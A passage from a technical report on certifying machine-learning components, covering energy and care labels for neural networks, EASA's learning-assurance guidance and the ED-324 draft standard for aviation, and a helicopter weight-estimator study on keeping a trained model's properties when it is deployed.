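| MobileNetV3 | 0.45 | 28.01 | 1.20 | 0.83 |

MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, needs about an eighth of the operations of ResNet-18 but took only 11% less time. AlexNet needs three times as many operations as MobileNetV3 but finished in less than half the time. Choosing a network for this processor by its operation count would therefore have been a mistake. Morik and colleagues suggest that this happened because the plain PyTorch code wasn't tuned for the hardware. If so, the result depends more on that combination of software and processor than on the network, which is why the combination should be measured.

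The paper's text says that MobileNetV3 uses more energy than ResNet-18, but in its measurements MobileNetV3 used less, both on the processor alone and with a graphics card. MobileNetV3 did use more memory, and training it took more energy (35.13 kilowatt-hours, compared with 6.55 for ResNet-18) because its training recipe used 600 passes through the data instead of 90.

The robustness grades are harder to defend. One test used sequences of images with growing disturbances and counted how often a network's answer changed from one frame to the next. The rate was 7% for MobileNetV3 and 8% for ResNet-18. Another measured how much accuracy fell on corrupted images relative to a baseline network, and gave 0.94 and 1.02, where lower is better. In the third, an attack program altered images to cause errors. The permitted size of the alterations started at 0.001 and was halved until accuracy barely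 dropped. This took 11 halvings for MobileNetV3 and 13 for ResNet-18. The result shows only what one attack could do within ten steps, and a better attack might succeed with smaller changes.

MobileNetV3 received grades of A and B for robustness from these results, and ResNet-18 received C and D. Morik and colleagues concluded that ResNet-18 should not be used in safety-critical areas. The grades exaggerate the difference because they come from quartiles. With only four networks, each quartile contains one, so the best gets an A and the worst a D however close their results are. The best would get an A even if all four were dangerous, and adding a fifth network could change the grades of the others. The raw numbers better support the paper's broader conclusion that deep networks in general are too vulnerable for such uses. A driver-assistance camera that changed its prediction on 7% of consecutive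 frames would be unacceptable whatever its rank.

### From care labels to energy labels

The group's later work kept the measurements and dropped the theory. Fischer, Jakobs and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Assessing Energy Efficiency of Machine Learning*, introduced labels in the style of the European Union's energy labels for household appliances and applied them to more than 20 models. A follow-up by Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023), *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, covered ten standard learning methods on ten data sets. Each measurement becomes an index relative to a reference model:

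index = (measured value / reference value)^σ,

where σ is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better. A model that draws half the power of the reference has an index of 2. Fixed ranges of the index then correspond to grades from A to E.

In the follow-up, the overall grade is a weighted median of the individual grades instead of the worst one. A logistic regression model for sorting newsgroup messages received an overall A even though its index for the number of parameters was 0.000. A median is reasonable for a shopper willing to trade one quality against another, but it removes the care labels' protection against a single serious weakness.

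Raphael Fischer, a co-author of both care label papers, explains the change of direction in a dissertation, *Advancing the Sustainability of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fischer writes that covering many methods with care labels "explodes in complexity" because experts would have to define criteria and tests for every method and component, and the architecture of a neural network alone would be a component with endless variants. Fischer adds that the well-performing models open to the public are all deep networks, which leaves little theory to compare. Morik and colleagues had already called scaling a pressing problem in 2022, and hoped that software would eventually generate the tests automatically from published proofs. *Towards More Sustainable and Trustworthy Reporting in Machine Learning* (Fischer, Liebig and Morik, 2024) presents the group's public reporting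 software, which produces the later labels without checks against theory.

Measurements without theory can still reveal deployment failures that a label grading only the method would not show. On one workstation, the small version of MobileNetV3 was only about half as accurate as the best model there, which Fischer thinks may be due to differences in hardware or library versions. In a separate study of plug-in accelerators, only half of the tested models ran on every processor. The image network NASNetMobile lost a significant part of its accuracy when it ran on an accelerator attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer.

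However, the energy figures have a large margin of error. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) measured the consumption of a workstation running 50 image and language models, using a plug-in meter and a camera to read its display. Common software estimates were off by up to 40%. The tool that tracked the processors' power consistently underestimated consumption because it did not measure parts such as the power supply and cooling. The care labels relied on similar readings from inside the processor. An error of 40% hardly matters when one algorithm uses 20,000 times as much energy as another, but it could matter for the 20% difference between MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18, unless the error is about the same for both.

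*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the later labels on 16 practitioners, most of whom had at least basic experience of building learning systems. Many liked the labels' simplicity, and one compared using them to shopping for a washing machine. But "robustness" confused many of them. One thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, whereas the label referred to disturbed images. Others could not tell how the overall grade was calculated. They also disagreed about who should issue labels. Several wanted a central or independent authority, while nearly half worried that an authority could be biased or corrupt, or that companies could trick the system. If people with some training misread a robustness grade, the original plan to serve users with no knowledge of the field looks optimistic.

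Other groups have taken up the energy labels. Duran, Castaño and colleagues (2024) at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya built *GAISSALabel*, a website that uses the index method to grade models from A to E. Its database held 2,007 models from Hugging Face. The site can run a model and measure it, but developers can also enter their own figures, and the training grade depends partly on the number of downloads.

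The European Commission is considering an official label. In April 2026 it opened a consultation to inform a study on energy use and the label's possible design, MLex reported in *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the label would cover energy and emissions, and the consultation focused on how to measure them during development and use. The Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the EU's AI Act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their energy consumption, but it accepts estimates.

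## Aircraft software rules and the place of learned components

Practitioners who tried out energy labels could not agree on who should issue them. In civil aviation, the maker gathers evidence that a part is safe, and a public authority decides whether the evidence is enough. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The existing rules assume that people designed the software from requirements. Regulators and industry are now working out what to require of a component that learned its behaviour from data.

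### From requirement to code to test

Engineers assess the hazards of each function and give the systems that perform it an assurance level, which determines how much evidence those systems need. Aircraft equipment has a development assurance level (DAL), given as a letter, and air traffic software has a software assurance level (SWAL), given as a number. The most demanding levels are DAL A and SWAL 1.

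Ordinary airborne software falls under the standard DO-178C. Engineers break down what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software. Programmers write code to meet those requirements, and testers check the result against them. A reviewer can use the evidence from this process to trace a requirement to the code that implements it, or to trace code back to its purpose.

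Suppose an engineer had written the collision warning from the first section by hand. The requirement might be to sound the alarm when the car is less than 5/3 of a second from impact at its current closing speed. The program needs one line to sound the alarm if g < 5v/3. A reviewer can match the 5/3 in the code to the 5/3 in the requirement, and a tester can try gaps just above and below the limit.

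The small network with six weights follows exactly the same rule. For a gap between v and 2v metres, its score is

(2v − g) − 0.5(g − v) = 2.5v − 1.5g,

which is positive when g is less than 5v/3. At smaller gaps the score is always positive, and at larger gaps it is always negative. Yet none of the six weights is 5/3, and no single weight corresponds to the requirement.

Testers also need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. For ordinary code, they can record which branches their tests run and add tests until every branch has run. This method, a form of *structural coverage*, can expose code that no requirement called for, because tests written from the requirements never reach it.

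Structural coverage is much less informative for a network. A program for the warning network needs a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products, and checks for whether each sum and the final score are above zero. Two test inputs are enough to run every branch. With a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the sums are positive and the alarm sounds. With the same speed and a gap of 60 metres, one of the sums is negative and the alarm stays silent.

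Now keep the code and change three of the six weights:

h₁ = max(0, 2v − g)
h₂ = max(0, v − g)
y = h₁ − 4h₂

The same two tests still run every branch and produce the same decisions, an alarm at 30 metres and none at 60. But at 10 metres, half a second from impact, the score is 30 − 40 = −10 and the alarm does not sound. Stricter coverage rules for decisions that combine several conditions would not help, because each decision in this code compares one number with zero. The same few lines could run a network with a million weights, and two or three inputs might still execute every line.

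### Learning assurance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, set up a joint committee on learned components in aircraft in 2019. The committee published its statement of concerns in 2021. The slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarize the gap in the existing rules in three points. First, engineers now work from data instead of knowledge in the form of requirements and models. Second, nobody can directly understand the design of a complex learned model, whereas earlier software was designed for people to read and audit. Third, the details that a machine learns do not trace back to functional requirements as source code does.

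EASA's approach to learned components is *learning assurance*, set out in detail in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The term covers all the planned work by which an applicant, the company seeking approval, shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The applicant must also show that the component meets its requirements, performs well enough on unseen data, and withstands disturbances. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects until formal rules exist.

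Engineers usually draw system development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. For learned components, EASA replaces the lower part with a W, made of two Vs side by side. The first runs down through data collection and model choice to training, then up through tests of the trained model. The second runs down from the trained model to a program on its final hardware, then up through tests of that program. The ordinary process for aircraft systems continues above the W, so the W begins with requirements from the larger system and ends with a check that the component meets them.

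EASA calls the learned component a constituent, which includes both the network and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For the collision warning, that would include the code that converts radar readings into metres, where an error could make the warning wrong even if the network is correct.

Since nobody can trace weights to requirements, certification relies heavily on the operational design domain. The applicant lists the conditions the component must handle, such as brightness, camera blur or weather, with a range for each. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the newest version of the concept paper, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can check whether an input was within the declared conditions even when they can't tell which requirement produced the output.

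Coverage therefore means something different for learned components. EASA asks applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of parameters in the domain. Ten parameters, each divided into four ranges, have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but only 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 pairwise combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include all 720 at least once, but measuring the error rate takes many more. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence would need 18,445 cases for each combination, or at least 16 × 18,445 = 295,120 in total. Even then, the tests could miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens together, because it involves three parameters.

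This form of coverage still suits a network better than a count of branches does. In the altered warning network, a test with a short gap and a high closing speed would have revealed the fault immediately.

### How well a model will do on new data

One of EASA's objectives asks the applicant for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The *generalisation gap*, G, is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. A bound has the form

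P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the accepted probability that an unlucky choice of training data makes the bound fail. This is a static property.

The concept paper gives an example from a line of theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in 1971:

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training examples. The *VC dimension*, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. For models that answer yes or no, it is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. A more flexible family can fit its training data by chance, so it needs more data before good results on that data are strong evidence that it will do well on new inputs.

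For a simple family with d = 10, about 1.3 million examples bring the gap between the two error rates under one percentage point at 95% confidence. If d is one million, the same guarantee needs about 124 billion examples, and ten million examples guarantee only a gap of less than 55 percentage points. EASA accepts that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

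It therefore allows applicants to obtain bounds from a large separate test set instead. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 test cases for a margin of one percentage point, whether a network has six weights or a billion. The bound uses no knowledge of the model or how it learned, so it would hold equally well for a program that guessed at random. Applicants can therefore meet the objective with a careful sample, even though it appears to require a theory of learning.

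Hoeffding's inequality requires statistically independent samples. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the training set, which is a weaker condition. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 18,445 frames in about ten minutes. If a developer trained a landing system on half the frames of a single flight and tested it on the other half, no frame would appear in both sets, but nearly every test frame would have an almost identical neighbour in the training set. Hoeffding's inequality would not apply, and a good score would be little evidence that the system works on a different runway.

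Another objective requires the applicant to verify the promised bound on the test data. If the applicant had derived the bound from that same data, the check would provide no new evidence, and another test set would be needed. Repeated attempts also use up data. EASA warns that if the developer adjusts the training after a poor result, the old test set may no longer be valid.

Some of the measures in Issue 02 don't seem right. For a chosen model, it measures *bias* by the average error on the training data and *variance* by how much that error varies. A model that had memorised its training examples would score zero on both but could still fail on new ones. Elsewhere the document uses high variance in its usual sense, as a sign of overfitting, and recommends methods that could reveal the problem, such as training on repeated subsamples of the data.

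### Checking the program that flies

The second V of the W-shaped process covers the deployed model, which EASA calls the inference model. Several objectives in this part correspond closely to the steps that turn a formula into a running program.

Before building the program, the applicant sets requirements for its memory use and worst-case execution time, and for how far its outputs may differ from those of the trained model. The applicant then identifies every conversion and optimisation, along with the tools and hardware each one uses, and confirms that none changes the model's behaviour by more than the agreed tolerance. After that, the applicant reruns the test data on the deployed model and repeats the tests with noisy inputs and under adverse conditions.

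The applicant must also examine differences between the training and final platforms, including their mathematical libraries, unless all verification is done on the final hardware. This requirement addresses faults like the one in Claude's top-k operation, which appeared on TPUs but not on ordinary processors.

A deployed network's outputs can stay within a set tolerance of the original's while the decisions based on them change. For example, at a closing speed of 18.1 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the original warning network outputs a score of 0.25 and sounds the alarm. If the deployed version rounds its inputs to whole numbers, the speed becomes 18, the score becomes 0 and the alarm does not sound, even though a change of 0.25 is within a tolerance of 0.5. Rerunning the test data would reveal the missed alarm only if the data included a case this close to the alarm threshold.

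An EASA objective could cover such cases. EASA asks the applicant to list the properties that the deployed model must keep and to verify that no implementation step has damaged them. This is the semantics preservation requirement under another name. Rounding the speed down violates the property "the alarm sounds whenever g < 5v/3" if that is on the list, but the same rounding may pass if the list includes only an average error rate.

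The concept paper expects that applicants will need specific methods such as formal proof to meet this objective. It also says that current formal methods for checking robustness appear limited to small regions around particular inputs. Engineers tried one method for preserving properties through implementation when they moved a helicopter weight estimator from training software to a flight computer, but no general method exists. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, criticise EASA for setting objectives without guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Issue 02 does suggest ways to comply, but for several of the hardest objectives it expects later research to supply the details.

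Hardware is another open problem. Existing aviation guidance covers multicore processors and several kinds of custom chip, but according to EASA it does not account for features of graphics processors such as non-deterministic pipelining, in which the timing of operations can vary from run to run, and complex interference between operations. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler processor, but the network will then be smaller or slower.

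The paper also considers models that a company buys ready-made. The buyer may rely on the supplier's documents for several training objectives, including generalisation bounds, but must meet those objectives itself if the documents are inadequate. The buyer must still test the deployed model's performance and verify that the model has kept its properties.

### Which components the rules would accept

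EASA does not yet regard this evidence as enough for the most critical functions. Under Issue 02, it will at first accept learned components only at DAL C or below if they were trained on labelled examples, and only at DAL D if they were trained on unlabelled data. It excludes models that continue to learn in service. EASA attributes these restrictions to limited experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

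Issue 02 also limits how much authority a component may have. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person who makes every decision, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically while a person supervises and can override them. These levels are separate from the assurance levels, so a system that only advises a pilot could still need a high assurance level if bad advice would endanger the aircraft.

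A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE is writing the industry standard that would put learning assurance into practice, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The draft presented in August 2025 had a similar scope, covering models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, up to DAL C. For air traffic systems, it also included software at SWAL 2, which EASA's Issue 02 excludes. An applicant could therefore follow the draft for SWAL 2 software and still be outside what EASA said it would accept.

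The standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. The web page for WG-114, EUROCAE's half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) are due in June 2027.

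EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. When it released Issue 02, EASA said a rulemaking task would develop generic rules and accepted ways to comply with them, suited to each branch of aviation. The resulting proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this framework to the regulations of particular aviation domains. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA was still moving toward domain-specific requirements in September 2026.

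The proposal, NPA 2025-07, also responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act (Chapter III, Section 2). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that authorities must apply the Act consistently with aviation's own safety rules and certification processes. Aircraft equipment makers would then meet the Act's requirements largely through EASA's specifications.

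On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper planned under its current AI programme, and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) says the paper also explores Level 3 systems, which might operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes another proposed change, under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its failures would otherwise require. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a dedicated EASA board would decide each case. One reason for such a rule is that refusing a useful warning system also leads to deaths. But the rule would require less evidence about the component because of a claim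 about its benefits, and a developer would need good evidence about the component to support that claim.

In the United States, the committee presented its draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. The report evaluates verification methods and does not set FAA policy.

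### When the requirement is wrong

Leveson's objection about unsafe requirements applies to all these rules. The collision warning, for example, sounds 5/3 of a second before impact, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has about 0.17 seconds left to brake. The car would still crash even if an engineer proved that the network follows the rule for every input, preserved that property on the chip and measured the network's worst-case execution time.

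The committee's slides state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Leveson would reject this, because a system can score highly on the wrong task. The draft also excludes human factors and information security, so compliance with ED-324 would not show whether a pilot notices an alarm, trusts it and knows what to do next. EUROCAE has separate draft reports on both subjects. EASA's 2026 paper for aviation authorities warns that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

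Defenders of component checks argue that these checks were never meant to replace analysis of the whole system. The committee's draft still requires a hazard assessment, which determines whether the standard may be used for a given function. EASA requires applicants to validate their requirements before training, and experts must check that the listed operating conditions and their ranges are correct and complete.

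Some of the objectives would have led Ariane 5's engineers to ask the right questions. A company that reuses a trained model must compare the operating conditions of the old and new uses. The same check on the rocket's inertial unit would have required comparing the trajectories of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. For ready-made models, EASA also requires the buyer to deactivate functions that the new system does not use. On Ariane 5, these would have included the alignment program after lift-off.

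These reviews still depend on people to list the conditions that matter. Ariane's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and a review of the remaining conditions could have found no fault. Leveson is right that checks on the component cannot repair such an omission, but the checks are still needed when the requirement is good. If the engineers changed the requirement so that the collision warning sounded four seconds before impact, the driver would have time to brake, provided that the weights did not silence the alarm when the car ahead was 10 metres away.

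## A helicopter weight estimator moved from training software to a flight computer

EASA asks applicants to show that no implementation step has damaged the properties of the trained model, but leaves the method to them. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, proposes a method and describes a trial on two networks for helicopters.

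The main example is a network that estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 quantities at each of 16 successive moments, or 320 numbers. It is *recurrent*, meaning it processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory from one step to the next. Three LSTM (long short-term memory) layers process the sequence both forwards and backwards, and a final layer turns their output into the estimate. The team trained the network in single precision in Keras, a training framework. The target processor was an NXP T1042, a PowerPC chip designed for embedded systems.

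### The trained model, its description and the deployed model

To try to keep the network's properties, a company could repeat every verification step on the deployed model and correct the program whenever a property had been lost. Alternatively, it could work out exactly what the training framework does and copy each operation. Valot and colleagues consider this copying very costly, and the result would match only one version of a framework that changes regularly.

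They instead write a description of the trained model, as the draft standard ED-324 proposes. It records the network's operations, its final weights and the flow of data between operations, but omits whatever matters only during training, such as the learning rate. Engineers then build the deployed program from this description, much as they would build ordinary software from requirements.

A description with two possible readings would defeat this purpose. Suppose it calls for adding two 8-bit integers, which can hold values from −128 to 127, and the inputs are 127 and 1. One program might wrap round to −128, and another might stay at 127. If the description does not cover this case, both programs comply with it, and a reviewer has no grounds for rejecting either.

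Valot and colleagues wrote their description in ONNX. An ONNX file holds a graph in which each node specifies an operator, such as matrix multiplication, and its inputs and outputs. The file also stores the weights as constants and records which version of the operator set it uses. The version matters because operators change. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 operator sets, with 149 additions and 217 updates. By design, ONNX's specification does not prescribe how to implement the network. A program may interpret the file or translate it into code, or a manufacturer may build the network into hardware.

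Moving the weight estimator to the flight processor took a lot of manual work. An existing tool exported the Keras model to ONNX, but the team always had to adjust the exported file to suit the code generators, which turn ONNX files into source code. None of the generators they considered supported the LSTM operator, so an engineer rebuilt the estimator by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and SCADE generated the C code. The team compiled the code with optimisation turned off to limit how much the compiler could rearrange the arithmetic.

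### The error budget

The designers choose several measures of the error between a model's estimate and the true weight, and set a limit for each. Under the definition used by Valot and colleagues, the deployed model can give different estimates from the trained model and still preserve its semantics, provided it implements the description and stays within every limit that the trained model met on the test data.

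The *error budget* is the part of each limit that the trained model leaves unused. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors, gives the simplest case. For any input, the deployed model's error can be no larger than the trained model's error plus the drift between the two models:

|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − f(x)| + |f₂(x) − f₁(x)|.

If the drift never exceeds ε, averaging over the test data gives

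MAE₂ ≤ MAE₁ + ε.

The trained weight estimator had a mean absolute error of 0.053, and the limit was 0.07. The deployed model therefore stays within the limit if its outputs differ from the trained model's by at most 0.07 − 0.053 = 0.017. If the trained model's error had been right at the limit, this calculation could guarantee only that an exact copy stays within it.

Valot and colleagues made similar calculations for eight measures. They give no units, so readers can't assume the errors are in kilograms. A few drift limits differ in the last digit from the values calculated from the other columns, presumably because of rounding.

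| Measure | Trained model | Limit | Permitted drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | at most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.079 | at most 0.09 | 0.009 |
| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |
| Explained variance score | 0.849 | at least 0.83 | 0.013 |
| Variance of the error | 0.005 | at most 0.01 | 0.03 |
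| Bias (average signed error) | −0.017 | at most 0.03 either way | 0.012 |

The strictest entry is for *R²*, the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers with the average weight scores 0. The same deployed model has to meet all eight limits, so the smallest permitted drift, 0.008, applies to the whole program. The engineers who build the program then need only this number and a set of the trained model's answers, not the helicopter's true weights or the error measures.

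The R² limit is strict here because the designers allowed R² to fall by only 0.011, from 0.841 to 0.83. The table's figures imply that the true values have a variance of about 0.031, so under this limit the mean squared error could rise by about 0.011 × 0.031 ≈ 0.00034. The separate limit on the mean squared error would have allowed it to rise by 0.001.

The step from this allowance to a drift of 0.008 contains a mistake. If e is the trained model's error on a sample and d is the drift, the squared error of the deployed model is

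(e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d².

The paper's appendix wrongly assumes that the average of ed is at most ε times the bias. Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias but need not cancel in ed. For example, if the trained model is wrong by +1 on one sample and −1 on another, its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 1. If the deployed model's outputs differ from the trained model's by +0.1 on the first sample and −0.1 on the second, the mean squared error becomes 1.21, while the paper's formula gives a maximum of 1.01.

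A bound that holds in every case has to use the mean absolute error, 0.053, in place of the bias, 0.017. The condition becomes

ε² + 2 × 0.053ε ≤ 0.00034,

which gives a permitted drift of about 0.003 instead of 0.008. R² is still the strictest measure.

Valot and colleagues also extend the method to classification networks, but did not test it on one. Such a network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. If the two highest scores are 2.00 and 1.90, a drift of 0.06 in opposite directions makes them 1.94 and 1.96, which changes the output. No simple formula converts an acceptable loss of accuracy into a permitted drift, because the permitted drift depends on how many samples have close scores. The method is therefore to compute, on the test data, the lowest accuracy that each of many drift sizes could cause, and choose the largest drift that keeps accuracy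 acceptable.

### Four levels of replication

The size of the drift depends on how much of the computation the description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each including everything in the previous ones.

| Level | What the description fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| SL0, mathematics | The function each operator computes on exact numbers | Little extra work, but the budget must cover every kind of rounding |
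| SL1, number format | The format of each number and the result when a value does not fit | A rule for out-of-range results in every operation |
| SL2, order of operations | The sequence of single additions and multiplications, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh | A complete breakdown of every matrix operation |
| SL3, mapping to hardware | The register or arithmetic unit for each step, and the way it rounds | Control over the compiler and processor as well as the code |

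The breakdown at SL2 is long even for a small network. A layer that passes 100 numbers to 100 units needs 10,000 multiplications and 9,900 additions, and the description has to specify the order of them all. Processors usually approximate functions such as tanh, which LSTM layers use heavily, with a polynomial, so the description has to specify that approximation too.

Even when the order of operations is fixed, some results can still vary. Many processors have a *fused multiply-add* unit, which calculates x × y + z and rounds once, at the end. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the two methods give different answers for 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Separate instructions round it to 5.61 and give 0.01, while the fused unit gives 0.0088. The compiler often decides which to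 use. It may also move an intermediate result from a high-precision register to memory, which rounds it again.

At SL3, the two models give bit-for-bit identical answers, and the error budget can be zero. According to Valot and colleagues, an earlier aviation project that considered copying a network this exactly found that it would take a lot of effort because running the trained model involves so many components. At a lower level, the developer instead needs a trained model that is more accurate than its limits require, by enough to leave room for drift between the two models.

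### Results on 4,288 samples

The team ran the weight estimator on the T1042 in single precision. They also modified ONNX's standard runtime to run the estimator on an Intel server in eight number formats. For each version of the estimator, they recorded the largest difference between its outputs and the trained model's on 4,288 test samples and compared that difference with 0.008.

| Number format | Processor | Largest drift | Within 0.008? |
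|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Intel server | 0.0000006 | yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Intel server | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 32-bit floating point | T1042 | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Intel server | 0.003 | yes |
| BF16 | Intel server | 0.02 | no |
| 16-bit integer | Intel server | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | Intel server | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integer | Intel server | 0.02 | no |
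| 10-bit integer | Intel server | 0.03 | no |

The program on the embedded processor differed from the Keras model by at most 7 parts in 10 million, about 11,000 times less than the limit. It is also well within the corrected limit of 0.003. This is good evidence that the hand-built SCADE version computes the same function as the Keras model, since a wrong weight or a missing connection would probably have caused a much larger difference.

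The 16-bit floating-point version has a maximum drift that the paper rounds to 0.003, which is well below the published limit but about equal to the corrected one. The version could still meet the R² requirement. To break it, the version would have to drift by nearly the maximum on almost every sample, always in the direction that increased the error. Calculating R² directly from its outputs would show whether it meets the requirement on the test data.

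BF16, the format involved in Claude's top-k fault, failed even though it uses as much memory as the ordinary 16-bit format. It has 8 significant binary digits instead of 11, so each rounding error can be eight times as large, and the largest drift was about seven times as large. The 16-bit integers did better than both because they use no bits for an exponent. The T1042 ran only the 32-bit version, so the results for smaller formats apply only to the server. A different chip or code generator could order the operations differently, which would matter most for a format already close to its limit.

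Moving to double precision brought the deployed model hardly any closer to the trained one. A 64-bit program follows the mathematical formula more accurately, but the trained model was a 32-bit program with its own rounding errors. The method measures agreement with that trained model, whose properties the developers verified, and a 64-bit program can differ from it as much as another 32-bit program can.

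The second network estimates the loads on a helicopter's structure. It has three ordinary layers and no memory, so the team could use two open-source code generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, which is designed for predictable running time. On 2,000 samples, both versions deviated by at most 7 parts in 10 million on the T1042, against a published limit of 0.015. The trained model's bias was close to zero, so replacing the bias with the mean absolute error tightens the limit to about 0.003, a bigger change than for the weight estimator. Both versions still meet this tighter limit by a wide margin.

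Some of the other results for this network cannot be checked. The paper marks BF16 and 14-bit integers as failures but prints their largest drift as 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.015. Because the paper gives the drift to only one significant digit, a reader cannot tell how far the real figures were from the limit.

### Inputs that nobody tried

The drift limit is a static property that follows by algebra from the trained model's results, provided the formula is right. Staying within that limit is a dynamic property, which the team checked only on the test inputs. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later research might prove a limit for all inputs. Rounding errors in a recurrent network can build up because each step uses the previous step's results, and other researchers have deliberately built networks in which tiny numerical differences change the answer.

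None of the 4,288 samples exceeded the limit, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one input in 1,430 would do so, provided that the samples are independent and resemble the inputs in later flights. If the program exceeded its limit on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of seeing no case in 4,288 independent samples would be (1 − p)^4288, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0007. For an estimator that produced one answer a second, that rate would still mean a violation about every 24 minutes. As with camera frames, successive readings from one flight are not independent, which may weaken the evidence.

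Developers could easily collect much more evidence of this kind. Unlike accuracy, drift can be measured without knowing what the helicopter weighed, by running both programs on the same input and subtracting one output from the other. A computer could therefore generate millions of inputs, including extreme ones that few flights would produce. Valot and colleagues propose adding a limit on the probability of excessive drift to the model description, and say that checking that limit might need specially chosen inputs. They also criticise EASA's corresponding objective for confining the check to the test set, which may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation.

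The tools that convert one model into the other are another weak point. In aviation, a *qualified* tool is one that its users have shown to be dependable enough to use without checking all of its output. Valot and colleagues do not claim that their exporter or the open-source code generators are qualified. They warn that it is unclear whether the two versions are equivalent unless the tool is qualified or has enough experience in service, or someone reviews the model before and after conversion. For the weight estimator, such a review would also have to cover the network that an engineer rebuilt by hand.

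*TorchLean* (2026), which describes a system for proving properties of networks, warns that proofs also face the implementation gap that Cordeiro and colleagues described. Comparing the trained and deployed models end to end can reveal a faulty conversion even when no one knows which tool caused it, but only if one of the chosen inputs triggers the fault.

Regulators want evidence about the program on its final hardware, and the comparison does provide some. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed program.

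### Repairing the description language

Even perfect tools would need a complete description of the model. Valot and colleagues find that ONNX more or less reaches the mathematical level, SL0, though the definitions of some operators lack critical details. It falls short of SL1 because it records number formats but does not define what happens when a result is out of range, as in the case of 127 + 1.

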